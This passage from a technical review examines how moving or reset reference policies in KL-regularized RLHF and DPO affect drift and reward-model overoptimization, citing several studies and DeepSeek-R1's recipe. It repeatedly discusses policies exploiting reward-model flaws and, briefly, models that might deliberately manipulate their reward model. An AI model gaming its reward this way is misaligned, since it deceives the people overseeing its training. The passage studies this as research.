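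To find out when training with a moving average is stable, Zhang and Ba analyze the lag, δ = θ − θ_ref. Consider one direction in the space of weights. Let a be the learning rate, g the push from the reward, and λ the sensitivity of the model's output to movement in that direction. For small lags, the KL divergence is about λδ²/2, so the penalty pulls back with strength βλδ. In each step:

- the policy moves by a · (g − βλδ);
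- the reference moves by (1 − η) · δ;
- the new lag is (η − aβλ) · δ + a · g.

The lag settles when aβλ is less than 1 + η, and this must hold for the largest λ in the model. If aβλ is between η and 1 + η, the lag oscillates around its final value before settling. For a fixed reference, the limit is 2 instead of 1 + η, so the two conditions are almost the same at η = 0.99.

If the push stays constant, the lag settles at

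δ* = a · g / (1 − η + aβλ)

At that point the policy and the reference each move by (1 − η) · δ* per step, so the distance between them stays constant. They keep moving together indefinitely unless η = 1.

Suppose, for example, that the reward pushes the policy by one unit per step and aβλ = 0.01. The table compares a fixed reference with an averaged reference at η = 0.99.

| Steps | Fixed reference: distance from start | Moving average: distance from reference | Moving average: distance from start |
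|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 43 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 525 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 5,025 |

The KL divergence in the training log would level off with either the fixed or the averaged reference. That means the policy has stopped moving if the reference is fixed, but if it is averaged, the policy is still moving at a steady speed and getting farther from the original model.

In real training, the reward pushes the policy less once the model answers nearly every training question correctly, so the policy slows down. If the push disappeared, a fixed reference would pull the policy all the way back to its starting point. With a moving-average reference, the policy and the reference would meet somewhere between their current positions, so the policy would move back by less than the gap between them.

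Replacing the fixed reference with an averaged one brought moderate and fairly consistent benefits in Zhang and Ba's experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 mathematics problems. The averaged reference raised accuracy from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and raised mean accuracy across six benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, so the higher accuracy did not reduce the variety needed to solve more problems.

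In a second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. Using a moving-average reference raised its average score from 31.2% to 34.8%. Computing the KL penalty more precisely, from the probabilities of the most likely tokens and not just the sampled one, brought the score to about 42% and accounted for most of the total gain.

WARP scored 10.6% on the same search tasks. Zhang and Ba attribute the low score to its whole-response penalty, which penalizes each token for the divergence of every later token. WARP differs from their method in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

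The recommended setting, η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps, makes the reference lag the policy by roughly 1,000 steps. After 500 steps, the original weights would still make up about 60% of the average. In a short run, such a reference loosens the original constraint gradually. The unlimited drift in the table would appear only in a much longer run, or if developers carried the average over from one run to the next.

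### When the reference stops regularizing

*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when the reference moves too fast. The team applied TR-DPO's hard updates to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, which creates images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. They trained on about 900,000 pairs of images that people had ranked.

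With a reset every 32 steps, the model lost the ability to produce plausible images. Less frequent resets did less harm. Kang and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which frequent resets move the reference away from the pretrained model until the reference also generates poor images. In this loop, staying close to the reference no longer preserves the policy's image quality, so the policy gets worse, and the next reset copies the damage into the reference.

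This failure can happen even when the reward is not faulty. The model may not learn how to draw from human rankings, even if they are right about every pair, because people ranked only finished images that were already reasonable. The pretrained model holds the rest of the knowledge, and a penalty for moving away from that model preserves the knowledge without anyone having to specify it.

As a remedy, Kang and colleagues allow the reference to move only within a region around the initial model. They regularly estimate how far it has moved by comparing its denoising loss with the initial model's on a small sample of preferred images. Once the estimate passes a threshold, they freeze the reference for the rest of the run. The policy can still move beyond the region, but it stays anchored to the frozen reference.

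Five automatic scoring models compared the trained models' images with those of the original model. The average win rate was 69.4% for DPO with a fixed reference and 76.8% with the restricted updates. Cutting the KL penalty to a fifth gave 69.5%. Resetting the reference to the initial model whenever it crossed the threshold gave 69.6%, so most of the gain depended on letting the reference stay some distance from the initial model.

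With the restriction, the choice of interval also mattered less, and resets every 32, 64 or 128 steps all beat the fixed reference. But the threshold needs tuning, and the distance estimate is crude. The true divergence can't be negative, but the estimate sometimes was, so the team used its absolute value. Two models can also have similar denoising losses on preferred images and still generate different images.

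Kang and colleagues considered a second penalty tying the policy itself to the initial model, but decided against it because it could hinder exploration. INPO and the mixed reference of He and colleagues do keep such a tie. The permitted region is a compromise between these designs and free resets, since the initial model does not affect training until the reference reaches the region's boundary.

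### Noisy labels and averages of past policies

*TPMM-DPO* tests how resetting the reference interacts with mistakes in the preference data. The researchers ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B. In each round, the current model wrote new responses, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a chosen share of pairs. Ordinary iterative DPO used the previous round's policy as its reference. The alternative used a weighted average of all past policies' parameters, with the averaging weights learned from preference data.

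The table shows win rates against the SFT model, judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Swapped labels | Latest policy, round 1 | Latest policy, round 2 | Latest policy, round 3 | Merged policies, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |

With clean labels, resetting the reference kept helping through all three rounds. With 10% of labels swapped, the win rate peaked in round 2 and then fell. The drop was steeper on prompts from another dataset, from 57.4% to 51.1%. The merged reference avoided the decline with 10% and 30% of labels swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels carried no information, so no reference could help.

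Random swaps are independent errors and should partly cancel over many pairs, so the decline in round 3 more likely comes from overfitting to particular wrong labels in a set of 12,000 pairs. The test does not cover systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers.

The experiment also has no run that kept the SFT model as the reference in every round, so it shows that a merged reference can work better than the latest policy, but not that either is better than a fixed one. A loss function designed for swapped labels, a different remedy for label noise, reached 65.9% at 10% noise. The same reward model both labeled the pairs and provided one of the two quality measures, though the decline also appeared under the separate GPT-4.1-nano judge.

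Averaging all past policies limits drift much more than a moving average that forgets old ones. Suppose each round is exact, the reward stays the same, and the reference gives equal weight to the log probabilities of every policy so far, including the original. Then

π_k ∝ π_0 · exp[(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) · r/β]

Ten rounds strengthen the reward's effect by a factor of 2.9, compared with 10 under plain resets. In the earlier ten-round example, the rare response would reach a probability of about 16% instead of 99.6%. The drift still has no fixed limit, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Averaging model weights is not quite the same as averaging log probabilities, and the learned averaging coefficients in *TPMM-DPO* can favor recent policies, so its actual drift could be larger. An equal average of the model weights also prevented most of the decline at 10% noise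 but reached only 63.7%.

### Relaxing the penalty while keeping the reference frozen

Developers can give a model more room without moving its reference. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from August 2026, introduces a method called CoKL, which keeps the reference frozen but applies the penalty only to correct responses. An automatic checker first divides responses into correct and incorrect ones. The ordinary penalty then has three parts, which restrict:

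- the total probability of being correct;
- the relative odds among correct responses;
- the relative odds among incorrect responses.

CoKL keeps only the restriction on the odds among correct responses. It penalizes the model for replacing one correct way of answering with another, but not for giving fewer incorrect answers.

The usual KL penalty limits accuracy. If the reference answers a prompt correctly with probability q, the optimal policy's odds of answering correctly are exp(1/β) times the reference's odds. With q = 0.3 and β = 0.5, accuracy can reach only 76%. At β = 0.1, the limit is above 99.9% for the same prompt, but only about 2% for a prompt that the reference answers correctly once in a million attempts. A fixed reference therefore limits accuracy mainly on hard problems.

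CoKL's optimal policy, in the ideal case, always answers correctly and keeps the reference's relative odds among correct answers. Resetting the reference each round approaches the same policy after many rounds, provided the reward is pass-or-fail and each round is optimized exactly. In principle, then, developers can reach this policy without moving the reference. CoKL also keeps correcting the odds among correct answers throughout training, whereas errors during resets can shift them permanently.

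The experiments trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, with the mathematics-trained model as the reference. Retention of mathematical skill was scored on a scale where 100 means no loss and 0 means as much loss as training without a penalty. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, CoKL scored 75.1 and the usual penalty scored 26.4. Both methods also improved chat slightly more than training without a penalty did.

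Most of that difference comes from the direction of the KL divergence. CoKL averages over the reference's responses, while the usual penalty averages over the policy's. An ordinary penalty that also averages over the reference's responses kept 72.9, with slightly lower chat scores. With the 4-billion-parameter model, both this penalty and CoKL kept only about 45. The experiments did not include a moving reference, so they do not show whether one would do better. CoKL also needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is often unavailable for advice, conversation or writing.

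### Benchmark scores and human likeness

None of these benchmark gains shows whether a model's output still resembles human writing. People played almost no direct part in the Llama-3-Base result. The training preferences came from GPT-4's scores, a version of GPT-4 judged the answers, and OpenAI's models had written the dialogues used for fine-tuning. The rise to 27.7% shows that updates helped the model produce answers that GPT-4 prefers.

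People may well prefer the same answers as GPT-4. Liu and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models. That figure comes from comparing many different models. It is weaker evidence about two versions of one model when training has pushed both toward GPT-4's preferences, because any preference GPT-4 has that people don't share would then affect the scores more.

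Tests with automatic checkers avoid this problem but measure even less of the writing. MixEval, like OlympiadBench, mainly measures whether answers are right, so its steady averages suggest that knowledge held up but don't show whether tone, hedging or honesty changed. In TR-DPO's jailbreak tests, which tried to provoke harmful answers, no method was resistant.

Small test sets also miss rare changes. AlpacaEval 2 has 804 prompts. If drift led a model to give a strange or manipulative answer once in 10,000 prompts, one run of the benchmark would have about an 8% chance of including such an answer, and the average score would hardly change.

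The curves of quality against KL divergence also show how far a model has moved from the SFT model, but not what has changed. A model could move the same number of nats by dropping factual errors or by learning to flatter. A more direct test would measure how much probability each successive model gives to new text written by people. Gorbatovski and colleagues' check on Pythia comes closest, but it used responses from the preference dataset, and DPO training directly changes the probabilities of those responses.

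## Experiments with a simulated human judge

To tell when a policy began to exploit its reward model, researchers need to know the true reward at many points during training, not just a benchmark score at the end. Collecting that many human judgments is expensive, so several groups use a large reward model in place of people. It labels the training data and grades the results, which lets them compare the proxy reward with the simulated true reward throughout training.

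### A gold reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design, in which a "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. The gold model had 6 billion parameters. It scored pairs of responses from the policy and always labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to about 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded the policy's gold score throughout.

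The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from the initial model. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Under reinforcement learning, the curve closely followed

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is three times b, for example, the gold score peaks about 55 nats from the initial policy and then declines, even if the proxy reward keeps rising. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher.

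In these experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. At a given divergence from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than the KL penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

Gao and colleagues also used the curve to predict the effect of repeated rounds. If developers split a total distance d into k equal steps and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be b · d · ln k higher than with a single round. A second round would add 0.69 · b · d, but a fourth would add only 0.29 · b · d. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances, measured as square roots of KL divergence, add up. They left testing this prediction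 to later work.

### Four rounds with fresh labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran such a test on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating human feedback. It took much of its setup from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024), which had prevented overoptimization by optimizing cautiously against several reward models at once and adding a small KL penalty.

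The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

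They compared three starting points for each round's policy:

- the SFT model, which discards the policy training from earlier rounds;
- an interpolation, which sets the new starting weights to (1 − η) · the previous starting weights + η · the previous final weights;
- the last policy, which they call "take last".

The KL penalty measured divergence from each round's starting weights, so the reference moved with them. Interpolation slows this movement but does not reverse it. After several rounds, the interpolated starting point is the SFT model plus a fraction η of every weight change so far.

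As expected, the divergence compounded, and by round four the interpolated and take-last policies were already far from the SFT model before training began. The take-last policies overoptimized in the first two rounds. In rounds three and four, their average gold score never rose above zero, even though each round had a new reward model trained on fresh labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning the policy had become so predictable that it rarely produced anything new. Policies that started from the SFT model and used the same method of choosing preference data improved every round.

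Interpolation also improved steadily on average, but seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover. After four rounds it was still behind the SFT start. It benefited considerably from a larger reward model of 160 million parameters, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might catch up in later rounds.

Returning to the SFT model was the most robust choice, but each round then has to relearn what the previous policy had already learned, and the final policy is limited to what a single round of training can achieve. All the improvement between rounds must therefore come from better reward models. Gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

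The researchers also compared three ways of combining preference data, by training the reward model on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on a sample of similar size from all rounds, or on everything collected so far. Using everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats from the SFT model. Training on only the latest comparisons still gave much better results than the first round, whose policy fell to negative gold scores beyond about 200 nats. Both reward models had the same amount of data, so the fresh responses themselves must have helped.

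The reason pooling helped further is less clear. By round four, the pooled set held 4,000 comparisons, and the experiment has no run with as many comparisons from the SFT model alone. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, so quantity may explain much of the gain. Coverage probably helped too. In every round, the mismatch between proxy and gold scores grew once the policy had moved beyond the responses in the reward model's training data. A policy that starts again from the SFT model produces responses similar to those of earlier policies as it trains, and the pooled data include comparisons of such responses.

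With the smaller reward models, merging the models was less effective than pooling the data. Averaging their scores or weights did no better than using the latest reward model. With 160-million-parameter reward models, training on the average or the lowest of their scores came close to pooling the data.

### Resetting the reference under one reward model

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* isolates the effect of the reference more cleanly. The researchers kept one reward model throughout and continued training the same policy to summarize Reddit posts, but reset the reference every 200 steps. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled 278,496 pairs of summaries from the SFT model, and the proxy reward model was the same size as the policy. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred a policy's summary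 to the human-written one in the dataset.

| Model | SFT | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets added about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but nothing for Qwen 1.5B. Pythia 1B trained with resets beat Pythia 2.8B trained with a fixed reference.

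TR-DPO stayed within 2 points of ordinary DPO. The researchers suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors a reset could help the policy avoid. That explanation must be incomplete, because Gorbatovski and colleagues found much larger gains from TR-DPO on Llama 3.

Resets did not help reliably on AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgments. The figures are win rates against the dataset's own answers.

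| Qwen 2.5 size | SFT | No KL penalty | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers repeated the whole process three times, from fine-tuning onward. A fixed reference scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% (30.4% on average), and resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4% (30.6% on average). Resets scored higher only in the run with the most accurate reward model, which suggests that they depend on an accurate one, though three runs are too few to be sure.

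The AlpacaFarm runs were also short. The 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval. The researchers stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. Early stopping already limits the damage from overoptimization, so resets may have had less to prevent.

### Why a weaker penalty did not match resets

The summarization experiments used Pythia 1B to test the equivalence between k resets and a penalty of β/k. One run used resets with β = 0.3, and another kept the original reference with β = 0.06. With exact training, both would reach the same policy after five rounds, or 1,000 steps. The comparison mentioned earlier, where proxy rewards were similar but the gold score was much higher with resets, is from step 1,200, one round later, when exact resets would correspond to β = 0.05.

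None of the constant β values the researchers tried matched the results of resetting the reference policy, and neither did the schedule that kept the original reference and divided β by the round number. That schedule is equivalent to resets when every round is optimized exactly, so the difference in results must come largely from inexact optimization or from noise in estimating the penalty.

Incomplete training can matter. Suppose a strange response exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 2 points more than ordinary responses. The original model produces it once in a million attempts, and four rounds of training have never sampled it or changed its probability. With resets, round five still applies the full β of 0.3 to any increase in that probability, so the round's optimum keeps it below 0.1%. With the schedule, β has fallen to 0.06 by round five, and the optimum produces the exploit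 almost every time.

A reset thus relaxes the penalty only for changes the policy has already made. This fits the researchers' explanation that resets keep the policy where the reward model has worked well. But if the policy has learned to produce the exploit by the time of a reset, the new reference is likely to produce it too, and the penalty no longer protects against it.

Within a budget of 1,500 steps, longer rounds, with more steps between resets, generally gave a higher gold score for the same divergence from the initial model. The researchers chose 200 steps per round because intervals such as 400 required too much compute.

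Three of the same researchers, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), had earlier separated the effect of the reference from that of the reward model in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They retrained the reward model between rounds without collecting new labels, reusing the original comparisons but giving less weight to responses that the current policy had become less likely to produce. They also moved the reference to the latest policy, since the new reward model should be most accurate on that policy's responses.

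On the summarization task with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving only the reference raised this to 67.5%, and also retraining the reward model raised it to 71.7% after three rounds. Moving the reference alone thus gave about two-thirds of the gain. Each figure comes from one seed, and across three seeds PPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Lowering β also improved PPO but did not match the full method.

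The remaining gain may come from retraining the reward model rather than from the reweighting. At the chosen settings, a pair of responses that had become e^100 times less likely would still keep about 90% of its weight, so the new reward model was trained on almost the same data as the old one. The new model may have had different quirks, which the policy had not yet learned to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues did not report retraining with equal weights.

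Qwen 1.5B gained nothing from resets alone, but in their experiments the full method raised its win rate on the same task from 80.5% to 89.6%, so the model still had room to improve. Although the two studies used different training algorithms, the contrast suggests that a new reward model can help where a new reference does not.

### The flat-optimum explanation

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers another reason why resets might help: exploits of a reward model tend to be narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy makes the proxy reward drop sharply. A policy on a broad, flat peak is more likely to be genuinely good.

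The argument has three steps:

1. Keeping the gradient small steers training toward flat peaks, where changing the weights slightly costs little proxy reward.
2. On a flat peak, two similar responses from the policy rarely receive very different proxy rewards.
3. If similar responses have similar true rewards, a large gap in their proxy rewards must be an error, so fewer such gaps mean fewer errors of this kind.

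The last step comes with a bound. Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring one response to another is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference in reward. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most t, while a share P of the policy's response pairs are similar but have proxy rewards that differ by more than K, which is larger than t. The proxy's average prediction loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

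2 · [σ(K) − σ(t)]² · P

With t = 0.1, K = 3 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.037 nats. For comparison, guessing at random between two responses has a loss of 0.69 nats.

Measurements during training fit this account. After each reset on Pythia 1B, the gradient grew and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, the policy became less sensitive to random changes in its weights, and the proxy became better at predicting the gold model's choices between the policy's own responses. The later part of a round therefore seems useful even after the proxy reward stops rising.

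These measurements show a correlation, and gradients generally shrink as training converges. A stronger test penalized the size of the gradient, with no KL penalty or reference. On AlpacaFarm, this raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for a fixed reference and 49.2% for resets. The gradient penalty also scored highest at the two smaller model sizes. The result supports the link between small gradients and accurate rewards, but it does not show that resets work by keeping gradients small.

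The theory has substantial gaps. The proof covers policies that output a point in continuous space with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model generates discrete text. It also needs a measure of similarity under which similar texts have similar value, but changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The proof also covers only narrow errors. A reward model that scores a response slightly higher for every extra sentence has a smooth error, and a policy could exploit it without reaching a sharp peak.

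### Why the two studies point in different directions

Wolf and colleagues found that continuing from the last policy could ruin training. In the summarization experiments, resetting to the last policy could improve training, although the two studies differ in almost every relevant respect.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Summarization with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 410M | 0.5B to 2.8B |
| Proxy size | 70M or 160M | Same as the policy |
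| Preference data | 1,000 comparisons per round | 278,496 comparisons in total |
| Reward model between rounds | Retrained on new labels | Unchanged |
| KL coefficient with a moving reference | 0.0001 | 0.2 to 0.4 for Pythia |
| Length of a round | 6,000 PPO steps | 200 GRPO steps |
| Alternative tested | Return weights and reference to SFT | Keep the weights, measure KL from SFT |

The strength of the penalty is probably the most important difference. At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats subtracts only 0.02 points from the reward, so Wolf and colleagues' choice of reference can hardly have mattered. PPO and GRPO apply the penalty differently, so their coefficients are not strictly comparable, but the gap here is at least two-thousandfold. The failure of take last is therefore evidence mainly about inheriting damaged weights, not about how a strong penalty toward a recent policy would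 have worked.

The two studies also changed different things. Wolf and colleagues reset both the reference and the policy's weights to the SFT model, which erased any exploit the policy had learned. In the summarization experiments, both kinds of run kept their weights and only the reference differed. Neither study tried combining the latest weights with a strong penalty for diverging from the SFT model in every round of fresh labels.

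The timing of a reset matters relative to when overoptimization begins, and the number of training steps is a poor guide to when that is. Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for a long time with almost no restraint, so it had already overoptimized by the time it became the next starting point. In the summarization runs, a strong penalty kept each round's target modest, so longer rounds could bring the policy closer to that target without taking it far from familiar outputs. Developers who train on real human feedback have no gold score to show that the true reward has begun to fall, so using a strong penalty within each round is safer than trying to pick the right moment to reset.

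Reward model quality also favored the summarization experiments. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in average true reward is at most

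s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, the limit stops rising once divergence reaches about 7.6 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 13.2 nats for 278,496. Further divergence exposes the policy to more of the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern using best-of-N sampling and direct reweighting of responses, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so these limits in nats do not carry over to PPO or GRPO. The principle probably still applies, and it implies that resetting the reference policy lets the trained policy move further without adding information about what people prefer.

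New labels add information, but Wolf and colleagues' results show that they may come too late to help the policy recover. The take-last policies received a new reward model every round and still failed to recover, while the summarization policies improved with a reward model that never changed. A new reward model can stop rewarding an exploit, but training can reinforce better outputs only if the policy produces them, and a policy that has lost most of its variety rarely does.

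Together, the experiments support moving the reference when the policy still performs well, the reward model is accurate and the penalty within each round is strong. If the policy has already overoptimized, returning to an earlier model is safer than using the current policy as the new reference.

### What small models and a model judge leave out

These experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they don't account for errors in human labels. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose responses that only appear to do what they want, and that the design leaves out this source of overoptimization. If a moving reference gave a policy more freedom to produce such responses, the change would register as an improvement in the gold score. The proxy and gold models may also share mistakes, in which case the experiments would not detect an exploit that works on both.

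One set of sample outputs from Ackermann and colleagues shows that the gold model's scores can differ from a careful reader's judgment. A Reddit user had left chocolate on a desk, and the dog had apparently eaten it. A DPO-trained model's summary wrongly said the owner had left the chocolate out for the dog, yet the gold model scored it about 3 points higher than the human-written summary. Another model's summary included the question "What do I do?" three times and scored only 1 point below the human-written one. A high win rate against human summaries therefore does not show that people would prefer the policy's writing.

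The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a policy still resembles the original model in ways that do not affect the judge's ratings. Ackermann and colleagues did measure variety on AlpacaFarm by grouping 20 answers to each prompt by meaning. The average number of distinct groups fell from 11.90 with PPO to 11.31 after three rounds of their method. The loss is small, and its cause is uncertain because their method changes the reward model as well as the reference policy.

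Most of the policies had 3 billion parameters or fewer. The largest with a moving reference was a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Its win rate rose from 64.9% with GRPO to 79.8% when Ackermann and colleagues also corrected the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, which gives some reason to expect similar behavior at larger sizes. But they compared only two sizes, and they did not expect either model to be able to deliberately manipulate its reward model. They warn that their trends may not hold for models that can.

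## What published training recipes disclose

The Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the reference policy 25 times while training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The model is roughly a hundred times larger than any policy trained with a moving reference in the simulated-judge experiments. Other developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, move the reference even more often or use no penalty for drifting from it. They describe these choices but rarely test them, so their recipes are better evidence of common practice than of what resets do.

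### Twenty-six references in one run

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the main settings for training R1-Zero. The team applied GRPO directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward came from simple rules that checked whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. The KL coefficient was 0.001. The run lasted 10,400 steps, and the team replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, dividing the run into 26 segments. They used the same interval for a 32-billion-parameter model.

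The team briefly explains that the policy can move far from the initial reference over thousands of steps, and that resetting the reference balances room to explore against stable training.

If every segment had reached its exact optimum under the same reward, the final policy would match one round with a coefficient of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. The real run departs from this ideal in several ways:

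- The segments stopped far short of their optima. At β = 0.001, one exact round multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e^1000. The first 400 steps would have made right answers almost certain on any training question that the base model had a realistic chance of solving. Yet accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose over the whole run, from 15.6% to 77.9%.
- Most questions did not recur in every segment. The run went through its questions only 1.6 times, with 12,800 of them in each segment. The β/k formula assumes that every round trains on the same prompt. Here, most segments could affect a given question only through the shared weights.
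- GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, so the balance between reward and penalty varies from question to question.
- GRPO's penalty does not push the policy in quite the direction the formula assumes. For responses sampled from the current policy, the gradient of DeepSeek's KL estimate is on average the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two models swapped. An exact round with this penalty would still leave wrong answers with a probability below 0.1%, but it would not follow the exponential formula.

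Dividing R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001 by 26 is a poor way to estimate how far the model moved, because the objective allowed very large changes even before the first reset. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to settle near its starting model, and that finding may be as useful as the coefficient for estimating the actual distance.

### Why DeepSeek left human reasoning behind

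Guo and colleagues deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning when training R1-Zero. They argue that human-written solutions often leave out steps such as reflecting on an idea and checking it, so a model that imitates them may not learn those steps. They also say that human examples limit performance, introduce cognitive biases and keep a model from finding better ways to reason that people do not use. Some movement away from human writing was therefore part of the aim.

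The model developed new habits during training. Words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. By then, the team had replaced the reference about 20 times, so the penalty measured how far the policy had moved from a model at most 400 steps older, which already had many of the same habits.

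A longer response limit, rather than the resets, could account for some of the increase in reflection. At step 8,200, the team raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Guo and colleagues suggest the mixing may come from DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose training data were mostly in those two languages. If so, part of the problem was already present in the original reference policy. They pretrained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data, although some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

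### Making the reasoning readable again

For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, the team reintroduced human input. They sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model used their versions as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says this first fine-tuning set had thousands of samples, while Lambert says it had more than 100,000.

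Four stages followed: fine-tuning on this set, reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and more reinforcement learning. Both fine-tuning stages went back to the original weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which resetting the reference never does. The trained models' behavior still carried over because the fine-tuning data included their outputs. About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were reasoning samples from the checkpoint produced by the first reinforcement learning stage.

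During reinforcement learning, the team added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of reasoning words in the target language. This is a much stronger restraint than the KL penalty. If half the words are in the wrong language, the reward falls by 0.5. At β = 0.001, divergence from the reference would have to reach 500 nats to reduce the reward as much.

The team tested this reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. Exact rounds would have kept the original odds between equally correct solutions in English and in mixed languages. The deterioration therefore suggests either that mixing languages helped the model a little, which would fit the small loss in coding, or that errors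 in training built up. The team varied only the language reward, so the test does not show whether a fixed reference would have slowed the deterioration.

The table follows the scores through the pipeline. CNMO is a Chinese high school mathematics olympiad, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
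| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

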